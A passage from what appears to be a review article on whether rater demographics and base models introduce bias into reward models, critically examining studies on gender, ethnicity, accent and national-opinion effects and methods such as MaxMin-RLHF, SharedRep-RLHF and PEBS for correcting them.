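| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 9 of 9 |
| Age | 3.7 | 8 of 9 |
| Gender | 2.5 | 4 of 9 |

The gaps are hard to compare across characteristics because a characteristic with many small groups will have a large gap by chance. If a reward model's true agreement rate were 60% for each of ten religious groups, and each group supplied 100 pairs, the highest and lowest observed rates would still differ by about 15 points on average. One model in the study had a gap of 10.1 points for religion that was not statistically significant. The significance tests are also flawed because they assume that the pairs are independent, even though each participant supplied many.

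The differences by ethnicity and location are consistent enough to take seriously, but they don't show that the reward models represent some groups' preferences less well. Participants wrote their own prompts, so different groups rated different replies. If one group asked more often about politics or religion, a reward model might agree less with its ratings because those conversations divide people of every background. A crossed design, in which every group rates the same replies, would remove this explanation.

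Li and colleagues suggest that the uneven distribution of data labellers around the world may have caused the gaps for location, ethnicity and religion, and that gender gaps were small because labellers are fairly balanced by gender. Both ideas are plausible, but the study had no data on the labellers who trained the models. PRISM's participants are a separate group, whose preferences the models failed to predict.

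To test whether reward models favour some groups' views, the researchers then had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group and compared the answers' average scores. Answers written as an American scored −5.30, compared with −6.10 for Latin America and the Caribbean. Non-religious answers scored higher than those of any religious group. The results for Asia were inconsistent. Answers written as someone from Asia scored slightly higher than those written as a European, but answers written as an Asian person scored lower than those written as a white person. The scores may depend on how GPT-4o imagined each role as much as on any views the group's members hold.

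In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) use the word "group" more loosely, applying it to academic fields. They had eight reward models score 2,000 paper abstracts from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science. They assumed that experts in every field write equally good abstracts, so a fair reward model should give each field the same average score. For every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different averages.

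These differences may not affect a chatbot, because only differences between scores for the same prompt matter. If a reward model adds two points to every physics abstract, the chatbot's best answer to a physics prompt stays the same. The study also does not compare demographic groups or raters.

Song and colleagues conclude that the best reward models are also the fairest, because the two highest-ranked models had the smallest gaps between fields relative to their average scores (10% and 12%). These percentages depend on an arbitrary zero point. Adding ten points to all of a model's scores would change its percentage without changing its preferences, and one model with a negative average had a gap of −112%. On the researchers' other measure, which compares the differences between fields with the variation within them, the top-ranked model had the second-largest differences of the eight.

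### From choices between pictures to generated videos

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced bias from people's choices between pictures to the reward models trained on those choices, and then to video generators tuned with the reward models. The study began with two public datasets, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, in which people chose which of two generated pictures better matched a caption. Three vision-language models identified the gender and ethnicity of the people pictured.

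The researchers sorted the pictures by activity, such as baking or driving, and looked at pairs with a man in one picture and a woman in the other. In HPDv2, people more often chose the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they more often chose the woman for 11 of 18. Neither split is far from chance. If men and women were equally likely to be chosen more often for each activity, a split at least as uneven as HPDv2's would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Pick-a-Pic's about 48%. Captions could also contribute, because people should choose the man if the caption mentions one.

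The results of the next stage are clearer because the reward models share a base model, CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text. Cai and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender, and had each reward model score them against a caption that said only "person". They then subtracted the women's average standardised score from the men's. The table also shows the results of tuning the same video generator with each reward model. Before tuning, 90% of the people in the generator's videos were men.

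| Reward model | Preference data | Score for men minus score for women | Men in videos after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (before preference training) | None | −0.07 | Not tested |
| HPSv2.0 | HPDv2 | 0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | Unreleased dataset | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic | −0.12 | 69% |

The HPSv2.0 result is consistent with a bias in human choices passing into a reward model and then into videos. The model started with almost no preference, was trained on data that leaned towards men, and came to favour men strongly. This is better evidence than an audit of the finished model alone, because CLIP's own preference can't explain the change. But the pictures could have differed in other ways. For example, if the better-made pictures in HPDv2 happened to show men, a reward model could learn to favour men from people who cared only about quality. Cai and colleagues had no information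 about who made the choices, so the result does not show whether male raters favoured men.

The other two reward models' scores for men and women did not differ significantly from CLIP's, yet both models greatly reduced the share of men in the videos. The researchers did not tune the generator with plain CLIP, so they can't say how much of the reduction came from preference data. The effect of HPSv2.1 also varied by setting. In another video generator, the share of men rose from 88% to 92% after its developers tuned it with HPSv2.1 and two other models.

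The same account is harder to apply to ethnicity. Cai and colleagues report a strong preference for White people in both datasets, 43% in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. But an appendix describes the same figures as the "ethnicity distribution" of the datasets, so they may show only how often White people appeared. If White people made up 43% of everyone pictured and 43% of those in the winning pictures, raters would have shown no preference for them. Measuring a preference would require comparing White people's share of the winning pictures with their share of the losing ones.

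There is no sign that the reward models learned to favour White people. Cai and colleagues converted each model's scores into shares across seven ethnic groups, so an even share would be about 14%. White people's share was 16% in CLIP and 10% in HPSv2.0. Training on HPDv2 therefore lowered their share, although the dataset was supposedly biased in their favour.

White people appear to have dominated the videos about as much after preference tuning as before it. The published scores seem to show that tuning with HPSv2.0 made them much less dominant, but this is probably an artefact. The paper defines a group's score as its share of the videos minus one seventh, so no score can be lower than −0.14, but some published scores are as low as −0.43. The figures add up if the researchers instead subtracted one divided by the number of groups that appeared, which varied between models. On that reading,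 White people made up about 89% of the people shown before tuning, and 87%, 93% and 88% after tuning with HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore.

Cai and colleagues also showed that a reward model can learn a gender preference from labels that consistently favor one gender. They made 2.94 million pairs of pictures that matched in activity and ethnicity but differed in gender, then trained one reward model on labels in which the man always won and another on labels in which the woman always won. The score for men minus the score for women was 1.53 in the first model and −0.74 in the second. Human raters would rarely be so consistent, and the experiment does not show whether a slight tilt in their choices would also produce a preference.

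### Men's and women's ratings of synthetic speech

Unlike most of these audits, *MOS-Bias* includes information about the raters. It analyses a public dataset of speech-synthesis and voice-conversion clips for which the listeners' and speakers' genders are known. On a scale from 1 to 5, men rated the clips 2.99 on average and women 2.89.

Men scored male speakers 0.103 points higher than women did, and female speakers 0.101 points higher. This is a main effect of the listener's gender. The interaction with the speaker's gender is close to zero, so there is no sign of an own-group bias. The difference between men and women was largest for poor clips, at 0.17 points, and almost disappeared for excellent ones.

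The researchers then trained a widely used type of scoring model on each clip's average rating, without giving it any gender information. When it scored whole speech systems, its mean squared error was 0.141 against men's ratings and 0.194 against women's. The researchers conclude that the model had learned a male standard, even though women supplied slightly more of the ratings.

The difference in error does not establish this. Because women supplied more ratings, the averages used for training were slightly closer to women's ratings than to men's. Even a model that matched men's average exactly would add only about 0.01 to its squared error for women (0.10²), about a fifth of the difference. Two other explanations could account for the rest:

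- Women's ratings varied more, which would make them harder to predict.
- The model may have scored all clips slightly too high. If it overshot men's average by 0.2 points, it would overshot women's by 0.3, and the squared errors would be 0.04 and 0.09. That alone would nearly produce the reported difference.

Comparing the model's average prediction with each group's average rating would show which explanation is right. This check requires knowing the raters' gender, so it can't be repeated for UTMOS, which gave lower scores to foreign accents, without similar records of its raters.

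### What comes from the base model

If two reward models trained on identical labels differ, the raters can't be the reason for the difference. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences occur in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They gave each reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

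Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The differences were moderate, with effect sizes of about 0.4. The pattern reversed when prompts were about the *worst* thing, so word familiarity alone does not explain the rankings.

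Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the language models before anyone had turned them into reward models. For this they used the ratio on which DPO relies. Apart from a scaling factor and a constant for each prompt, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is:

r(answer) = ln P(answer under Llama) − ln P(answer under Gemma)

They weighted this difference by how likely the two models were to give the answer, so that words neither model was likely to produce did not dominate the results. "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

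The researchers then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With a different dataset, about 100,000 pairs brought them close together, but reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

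These experiments used one-word answers and measured preferences between words about values, not the treatment of any group of people. They show that a base model can have a lasting effect on a reward model, but not that this effect causes the gaps found in the audits of dialect or opinion. Because of this effect, a difference between two companies' reward models isn't reliable evidence about their raters.

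The same problem arises with generated video. Before any preference tuning, the two generators that Cai and colleagues examined showed men 74% and 88% of the time, although men made up about 45% of the people in the relevant clips of a large video dataset used to train them. The researchers suspect that the skew toward men came from the image models the generators were built on.

Mire and colleagues list each model's training data, which allows a rough comparison of the effects of preference data and base model. Two reward models, built on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, were trained on the same preference data. Both lost about two points of accuracy in AAL, but on the human-written texts the Mistral model slightly favoured WME (d = 0.08) and the Gemma model favoured AAL (d = 0.17). Four reward models built on Llama 3 8B, each trained on different data, lost between two and six points. The loss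 of accuracy may therefore depend more on the preference data, while which variety a model favours may depend more on the base model.

Li and colleagues' results also suggest that preference data has an effect. Two of their reward models were built on Mistral 7B but trained on different preference data. Agreement with users varied across locations by 8.1 points for one model and 5.1 for the other. These comparisons involve only a few models, which also differed in training method and sometimes in size. Even if the preference data caused the differences, the reason could be its topics, its answers or the use of AI judges rather than who did the rating.

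## Experiments that change whose ratings a model learns from

A more direct test of premise 4 than an audit is to train the same model several times and change only the labels.

### Changing the labels by hand

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest experiment of this kind, which added an artificial bias to preference labels. Language models recommended one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The person's name and pronouns varied while the rest of the description stayed the same. If a preference label went against the gender stereotype, the researchers flipped it with probability q. They then fitted reward models to the altered labels and fine-tuned language models on the answers each reward model scored highest.

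As q rose, language models trained with ordinary reward models made substantially more stereotyped recommendations, including for films, although the training covered only jobs. Bias in labels can therefore pass through a reward model into a language model's behaviour.

Real raters may introduce much less bias. If the unaltered labels favoured the stereotype half the time, the 54.5% rate in the earlier 80/20 example would correspond to a q of only 0.09.

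### Training on one group's ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 responses were an uncensored language model's answers to prompts about gender. For some of them, the researchers told the model to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

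The researchers then compared liberals with conservatives, White with Black raters, and women with men. For each comparison, they used DPO to train one copy of a language model on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from both groups. They repeated this with seven language models. GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' responses for toxicity or for emotional awareness, meaning how well a response recognises the user's feelings. The table also shows how the groups' own ratings differed.

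| Groups compared | Difference between the trained models | Difference between the groups' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Liberal-trained models 5.0 points higher on emotional awareness | Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 1.27 times as great |
| White and Black | White-trained models 4.7 points higher on emotional awareness | Black raters' odds were 1.44 times as great |
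| Women and men | Women-trained models 3.4 points lower on toxicity | Men's odds of giving a higher rating for toxicity were 0.82 times as great |

All three differences between the trained models were statistically significant, and each appeared only in the quality that the raters had judged. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from models trained on men's.

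Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the gap between the women's and men's models. Keeping only majority votes instead of every rating made a difference of 8 points, which was also larger than the gender gap. The other two gaps were larger relative to the effect of training, because training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised it by only about 8 points.

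Black and conservative raters gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. One possible reason is that DPO learns from comparisons between responses, so a group's tendency to give higher ratings overall cancels out.

The scorer, GPT-4o mini, may also explain the difference. Two human experts checked its scores on 50 responses and agreed with about 85% of them, but this check does not show whether Black raters would have agreed as often as White raters. If GPT-4o mini scores emotional awareness most like White liberals do, models trained on ratings from White raters and from liberal raters will score higher even if every group's ratings were equally useful for training. People from each group would need to judge the outputs to settle this.

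### Seven models but one sample of raters

Ali and colleagues found consistent effects across the seven language models, but all seven learned from the same samples of ratings. The consistency therefore shows that the two sets of ratings in each comparison differed, but not that another sample of Black and White raters would differ in the same way.

The group averages could depend a lot on who happened to be in the sample, because members of the same group disagreed considerably. Agreement on toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

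The two groups in a comparison also rated partly different responses. Each participant saw five randomly chosen responses, so the study's 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness and together would have covered about a third of the 1,761 responses. If the researchers drew the same number of White ratings at random, only about a third of the responses in one dataset would also appear in the other.

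The researchers could check their result with shuffled groups, as Orlikowski and colleagues did. They could mix the Black and White raters, divide them at random, train a model on each half and repeat this many times. A real group effect should produce a larger gap than most of the random splits do. The check is worth running because the value of demographic information is still in dispute. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports a different conclusion from Orlikowski and colleagues' on the same toxicity data.

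Even a confirmed group effect would not establish an own-group advantage. All the prompts concerned gender, so the experiment can't show whether Black raters judged material about Black people differently from material about White people. Women may have been stricter about toxicity towards women, or about toxicity in general. The ratings also had no known right answer, so differences between groups can't be counted as errors in perception.

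### Classifiers trained on three rater pools

Goyal and colleagues avoided the problem of different material by having their African American, LGBTQ and control pools all rate the same 25,500 comments. They then trained a separate toxicity classifier on each pool's ratings. Like a chatbot's reward model, a toxicity classifier learns from human ratings to give any text a score.

The table shows each classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one.

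| Test set | Control raters | LGBTQ raters | African American raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Comments from the original news platform | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The classifier trained on LGBTQ ratings did best on the first two sets and worst on the third, which was labeled by a general crowd of raters. A classifier that had learned LGBTQ raters' standard would score lower on that set if their standard differed from the crowd's, even if theirs was better.

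A more specific test compared harmless sentences containing an identity term with toxic sentences without it. A classifier that treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity does badly on this test. The classifier trained on LGBTQ ratings did better than the control classifier for "queer" and "homosexual", and slightly better for "gay". The one trained on African American ratings did worse than the control for "gay" and "queer".

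This looks like an own-group advantage passing into a trained model, and it is the closest existing result to the one that premise 4 predicts. But the classifiers trained on LGBTQ ratings and on African American ratings both improved on sentences containing "muslim" too, so shared group membership can't explain every gain. The researchers trained only one classifier per pool, and a second training run or a second set of raters might have given different results. The individual ratings are public, so anyone could test this by training many classifiers on different subsets of each pool.

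### Preferences from different countries

Another team used DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, one each on preferences from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each copy learned from about 600 pairs of PRISM replies, all from conversations on neutral topics.

The US and UK models wrote in slightly different styles, differing reliably on three of 22 measures. The US model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the UK model used more question marks, with effect sizes from 0.17 to 0.27. A classifier using all 22 measures identified which model wrote a reply 52.7% of the time, but always guessing "US" would have been right 51.7% of the time, because 150 of the 290 replies came from the US model. The differences in style may not come from the raters, because PRISM participants rated replies to their own prompts.

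The team then tested whether the models had absorbed national opinions. They compared each model's answers to international survey questions with the answers of people in each country and scored the similarity from 0 to 1. A model's own-country advantage was its similarity to its own country minus its average similarity to the other three.

| Model trained on raters from | Own-country advantage |
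|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |
| Chile | −0.033 |

None of these figures differed reliably from zero. They mostly reflect a main effect of country, because all four models matched American and British opinions (about 0.74) better than Chilean and Mexican ones (0.70 to 0.72). Averaging the four figures cancels that effect and leaves −0.0015, so there is no sign that raters passed on their own country's opinions.

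### What the null result can rule out

The result rules out a large transfer of national opinion under these conditions, but not a moderate one. The confidence interval around the US figure of 0.022 included zero, so if it was roughly symmetrical, it also included 0.044, nearly the whole range of the similarity scores.

Direct comparisons between models were more precise. For example, the UK model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean model did, by a statistically significant 0.0024. But the team trained only one model per country, so differences of this size could come from chance variation between training runs.

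A sample of 600 pairs also contains little information about weak preferences. Suppose, as in the earlier style example, that raters in one country choose a style 57.4% of the time and raters in another choose it 42.6%. If the two replies differed in that style in every pair, the gap between the countries would be about five standard errors. If they differed in only one pair in ten, it would be about 1.6 standard errors, and even a perfect analysis of the labels could miss it.

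The experiment is even weaker evidence about perception, because its raters judged text on neutral topics, which gave them few opportunities to misread a person from another group.

### Models that match their largest rater group worst

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ghost Annotator* that changing the rater pool may not help. They asked four language models to rate online posts for offensiveness, hate and similar qualities, and compared the models' ratings with those of human annotators. Men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were the largest demographic group in the main dataset, yet in most comparisons the models matched their ratings worst. The researchers conclude that recruiting more annotators from a group is not enough, and suggest that the mismatch comes from the pretraining text.

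To measure the match, they first calculated how badly each annotator's labels fitted a model's predicted probabilities, and summarised the results in a profile of three numbers. They made a similar profile for the model, which they called the "ghost annotator", using only posts to which the model gave a label that no human had chosen. They then found the quarter of all annotators whose profiles were most like the ghost annotator's, and counted how many people from each group were in it. If the groups didn't differ, about 25% of each group would be in that quarter.

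Nobody trained these models on the annotators' labels, so the number of annotators from Sub-Saharan Africa couldn't affect the models. The study therefore can't show what would happen if a developer trained on more ratings from that region.

The group, with 169 members, was also only two people larger than the next largest. All ten groups in the comparison had at least 123 members, so their sizes varied too little to test whether size matters.

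The mismatch is small in most of the results. When Lai and colleagues built the ghost from three other datasets, about 21% or 22% of the 169 young men from Sub-Saharan Africa were in the closest quarter. This is about six people fewer than expected, or roughly one standard error. Within the main dataset, the share ranged from 13% to 27% depending on the model, and the group came last for only two of the four models.

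The researchers' best argument that the cause lies in pretraining is that all four models gave almost the same result with the other three datasets. But the published shares correspond to whole numbers of people only if each annotator counts four times, perhaps once for each model. In that case, the four results share most of their data and would be similar whatever the cause.

It isn't clear that resembling the ghost means agreeing with the model, since the ghost's profile comes only from posts on which the model disagreed with everyone. The paper suggests at one point that the ghost identifies the moderators whom a model *least* resembles.

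Pretraining could still be the cause, since Christian and colleagues found that base models have a lasting influence. Lai and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis and did not test it by changing a model's pretraining data.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) measures how often a language model's labels differed from individual people's labels in three datasets. The error rates ranged from 15% to 39%, and none of 21 tests for differences between demographic groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. However, some groups may have had as few as 30 labels, so the tests could have missed moderate differences.

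### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combines real raters from two groups, material from both groups, a known right answer and a separate reward model for each rater pool. Cloned voices would make such an experiment practical.

The researcher would record speakers with two accents, X and Y, and clone each voice. Raters would hear a real recording and a clone of the same speaker, and try to pick the real one. There would be 100 raters with each accent, and each group would be divided into five pools of 20. Every pool would label the same 4,000 pairs, half with X speakers and half with Y speakers, so each rater would judge 200. The researcher would then train one reward model per pool, starting from the same base model, and test all ten on new speakers.

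This would require 40,000 labels. The raters would cost about $6,000 at 30 seconds per pair and $18 an hour, which is roughly what Ali and colleagues paid their participants.

Using five pools of raters per group would show how much reward models differ when their raters come from the same group. It would also provide a shuffled control, because ten pools can be divided into two sets of five in 126 ways. If the raters' accent matters, the true division should produce a larger own-group advantage than nearly all the others. Testing the base model before training, and repeating the experiment with a second base model, would show which effects come from the base model rather than the raters.

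The main measure should be the gap between a reward model's scores for the real and cloned clips, because accuracy alone could miss the effect. With enough labels, the model could learn to rank the real clip first for both groups, but the gap would still differ between them, as in the earlier voice example (about 2.0 for the raters' own group and 1.2 for the other).

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
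| Raters have an own-group advantage, and each reward model has larger score gaps for speakers with its raters' accent | The advantage propagates, as premise 4 predicts |
| Raters have an own-group advantage, but the reward models do not | Training removes the advantage, which is evidence against premise 4 |
| All reward models have smaller gaps for Y speakers, by a similar amount | The recordings, the clones or the base model are the cause |
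| Reward models trained on Y raters have smaller gaps for both accents | Y raters were less accurate in general |
| Raters have no own-group advantage | Premise 2 fails for this task, and premise 4 remains untested |

The researcher could also calculate how large the reward models' own-group advantage would be if the models reproduced the raters' choices exactly. An observed advantage close to this prediction would mean training passes the raters' error on unchanged, and a larger one would mean training amplifies it. A null result would be strong evidence against premise 4 only if its confidence interval excluded even a fraction of the predicted advantage, such as a quarter.

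A second set of pairs could test for a tilt towards the rater's own group. Each pair would contain two real recordings, one from an X speaker and one from a Y speaker, and raters would pick the one that sounded more human. Since both speakers are human, neither answer is correct. If each group of raters favoured its own speakers, and the reward model trained on that group's ratings also scored those speakers higher, the tilt would have propagated.

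The same design could work for text if the writers supplied the right answers. Sarcasm is promising because readers from different countries seem to interpret it differently. *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?* (Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2016) studied Indian annotators who labelled American text. According to *iSarcasm* (2019), Indian and American annotators disagreed more than annotators of the same nationality did. That disagreement doesn't show who was right, but the labels in the *iSarcasm* dataset reflect what the writers intended. With posts from both countries labelled this way, Indian and American raters could pick which of two posts was meant sarcastically, and the researcher could train a separate reward model on each group's choices.

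## Choosing raters and correcting their ratings

A developer who finds that raters judge some groups' material badly can recruit different people, combine or correct their ratings, change the training data, or use AI models as raters. Each remedy addresses only some of the four kinds of bias described earlier. Perceptual training, for example, is meant to correct a rater's lower sensitivity and would not change the rater's standards.

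| Remedy | Lower sensitivity | Shifted criterion or favouritism | Different standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of raters from each group | Spreads the loss evenly | Cancels opposite leanings | Counts each group's standard equally |
| Matching raters to the material | Avoids the loss | Can make favouritism worse | Applies the target group's standard |
| A reward model for each group | Moves the loss between groups | No help | Protects the worst-off group |
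| Correcting each rater's scale | No help | Helps if done separately for each target group | Evens out strictness |
| Estimating a bias towards a chosen attribute | No help | Helps if the developer knows the unbiased level | May remove a defensible preference |
| Weighting raters by accuracy | Helps if some answers are known | Helps a little | No help |
| Removing inconsistent raters | Helps with random errors | No help | No help |
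| Rebalancing data or penalising unequal scores | No help | Helps | May remove a defensible preference |
| Using AI raters | Depends on the model | Brings in the model's own leanings | Applies the model's standard |

### Three ways to build a rater pool

A representative pool has the same mix of groups as some population, such as a country's adults or a product's users. A group that makes up 5% of that population supplies only 5% of the raters who judge its speech or faces. An equal pool has the same number of raters from every group. In a matched pool, each item goes to raters from the group it shows, quotes or discusses.

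Matching raters to the group whose material they rate helps most when the bias is lower sensitivity. In the earlier 80/20 example, the reward model learned a gap of 0.59 on the minority's material. A pool split equally between the groups raised this to 0.74, and a matched pool would restore the full 1.00. In practice, the benefit depends on the task. It was much larger for accented speech than for emotions in social media posts.

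Matching can also cost less than an equal pool. Suppose a developer wants five labels for each of 10,000 items, and 500 of the items concern group B. An equal pool of two groups would need 25,000 labels from group B, while a matched pool would need 2,500. Equal pools become harder to fill as the number of groups grows. The DIVE image dataset had 30 categories of raters, and one more two-way distinction would have doubled that number. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the labelling company also set pay by country and education, and its highest hourly rate was more than three times its lowest.

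Matching raters to the target group risks favouritism, because no outsiders balance the matched raters. Suppose these raters have the higher sensitivity from the earlier voice example (d′ = 1.68) but lean towards accepting speakers as real members of their group (c = 0.3). They would wrongly reject only 13% of real speakers but accept 29% of fakes, more than the 25% accepted by the less sensitive outsiders in that example. A developer could detect this by including known fakes in the rating work. Judgments of harm can't be checked this way, so the developer would have to decide whether the target group's own standard is the right one.

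Matching raters to speakers also fails when a rater has to compare a clip of an X speaker with a clip of a Y speaker, because neither group of raters matches both. An equal mix of X and Y raters is safer in that case, provided the two groups are biased in opposite directions.

A developer can reweight an existing pool instead of recruiting a new one. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which recruited raters through Prolific, adjusted ratings of 28 language models to match census data on 22 demographic groups. To give two groups equal weight in a pool that is 80% group A and 20% group B, a developer would multiply each group-A label by 0.625 and each group-B label by 2.5. A thousand labels would then carry about as much information as 640 unweighted ones. Reweighting also magnifies the quirks of the few raters it counts most, and it can't represent a group that is missing from the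 pool.

### The group data that matching needs

To match raters to material, a developer must know each rater's group and the target group of each item. Raters may not want to tell an employer their ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, especially if the answer affects how much work they get. Others might falsely claim to belong to a group that is in demand. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) reports that even in PRISM, a research project, only about 93% of the 1,500 participants had complete demographic records.

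Raters who withhold their group may also differ from those who disclose it, so a matched pool could represent a group poorly. A short test with known answers would avoid part of this problem. To find raters who can hear a particular accent accurately, a developer could select people by their scores on real and cloned clips, without asking where they come from.

Outsiders can rarely tell how developers choose raters. Chalkidis found that Google, in its first Gemini report, gave no specifics about how it trained or screened raters and stated only that the data collection met its best practices.

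### Keeping every rating

After collecting ratings, the developer has to combine them. Ali and colleagues compared five ways to combine the toxicity ratings described earlier. They trained seven language models on each version of the data and measured how much less toxic the models' answers became.

| What the training data kept | Reduction in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
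| The average rating | 22.9 |
| The majority rating | 15.8 |
| One rater's rating | 14.6 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal, but the training sets also differed in size. Keeping every rating provided 5,475 ratings, while majority voting provided at most one label for each of the 1,761 responses. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so requiring full agreement left only about 260.

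Size can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves one label per response and did almost as well as keeping everything. Averaging doesn't preserve disagreement either, but unlike a majority vote, it keeps some information about how strongly the outvoted raters felt, and this may be what helped. Finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more, which fits this explanation. The reduction was 24.2 points with five-point ratings, 22.5 with three-point ratings and 19.8 with two-point ratings, although the two-point version also lost the neutral ratings. *The Sign Estimator* makes a similar criticism of the standard way of pooling preferences, which can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

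Keeping every rating does not change the balance between groups of raters. If group A supplies 80% of the ratings, it still supplies 80%, and an error that its members share stays in the data. However, keeping every rating takes little effort and lets the developer look for such errors later.

### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a more radical way to protect a minority in 2024, called MaxMin-RLHF. The developer sorts the raters into groups and trains a separate reward model on each group's labels. The language model then learns to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off:

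maximise, over language models π: min over groups u of { E[r_u] − β · KL(π, π₀) }

Here E[r_u] is the average reward that group u's reward model gives to the language model's answers. KL measures how far the language model has moved from its starting version, π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

This method suits groups with different standards. If most raters tolerate an insult that a minority finds unbearable, the minority's reward model will give it a very low score, and the language model will learn to avoid it. But the method does not check whether a group's ratings are accurate, so it also protects ratings that reflect favouritism or mistakes.

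Lower sensitivity can also make a group look worse off than it is, because raters who notice only half of each quality gap produce a flatter reward model. In the 80/20 example, suppose that 95% of the material concerns group A, and that the true gap between two outputs and the penalty β are both 0.1. Group B's raters notice only half the gap on group-A material, so MaxMin-RLHF would follow their reward model everywhere. The language model would choose the better output 73% of the time on group-B material and 62% on group-A material. Compared with ordinary pooling, which gives 65% and 71%, the minority would gain eight percentage points on 5% of the material, and everyone would lose nine on the rest.

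Comparing the groups also requires a common zero point, which the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't provide. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge this in *SharedRep-RLHF* and rely on an extra assumption about the form of the rewards to make groups comparable.

SharedRep-RLHF mainly addresses the problem that a small group supplies too few labels to train a good reward model. When the paper repeated a small experiment from MaxMin-RLHF, the minority came close to parity with the majority only once it supplied about 20% of the data. SharedRep-RLHF therefore learns part of the reward model from everyone's labels. A shared layer turns each answer into a few features that matter to people in general, and each group has its own weights for combining them. A group that supplies 100 of 10,000 labels then has to determine only a few weights from its own data.

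Mukherjee and colleagues tested the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems, using simulated groups. In the mathematics task, the majority mostly wanted short answers and the minority mostly wanted answers that teach by asking questions. Both groups also gave some weight to correctness. The table shows how well the trained models satisfied the minority. If the minority's preferences had been known perfectly, the scores would have been 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

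| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority was small, but worse on mathematics once the minority reached 15%. MaxMin-RLHF did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs. The simulated groups shared a preference by design, as SharedRep-RLHF assumes, and they never misjudged an answer. The experiment therefore supports using SharedRep-RLHF to represent small groups' tastes, but it did not test how the method handles errors of perception.

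### Correcting each rater's scale

Some raters score everything high, and some use only the middle of the scale. Raj's method, PEBS, corrects for both habits after the developer has trained the reward model. It treats a rater's score for an output as a straight-line function of the reward model's score, r:

rating = α · r + β + noise

The offset, β, is the rating this person would give an output that the reward model scores at zero. The slope, α, is how much the person's rating rises for each extra point from the reward model. PEBS has four steps:

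1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences.
2. Fit a separate line for each rater, using that person's own ratings.
3. Estimate how much raters truly differ (τ²), by taking the variance of the fitted values and subtracting the part that chance would produce.
4. Pull each rater's values towards the average. The weight on the rater's own value is ω = τ²/(τ² + V), where V is the uncertainty of that rater's estimate.

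Suppose a rater's fitted offset is 12 points below average and τ² is 100. If V is 50, ω is 0.67 and PEBS uses an offset 8 points below average. If the rater has rated so few outputs that V is 300, ω is 0.25 and PEBS uses an offset only 3 points below average.

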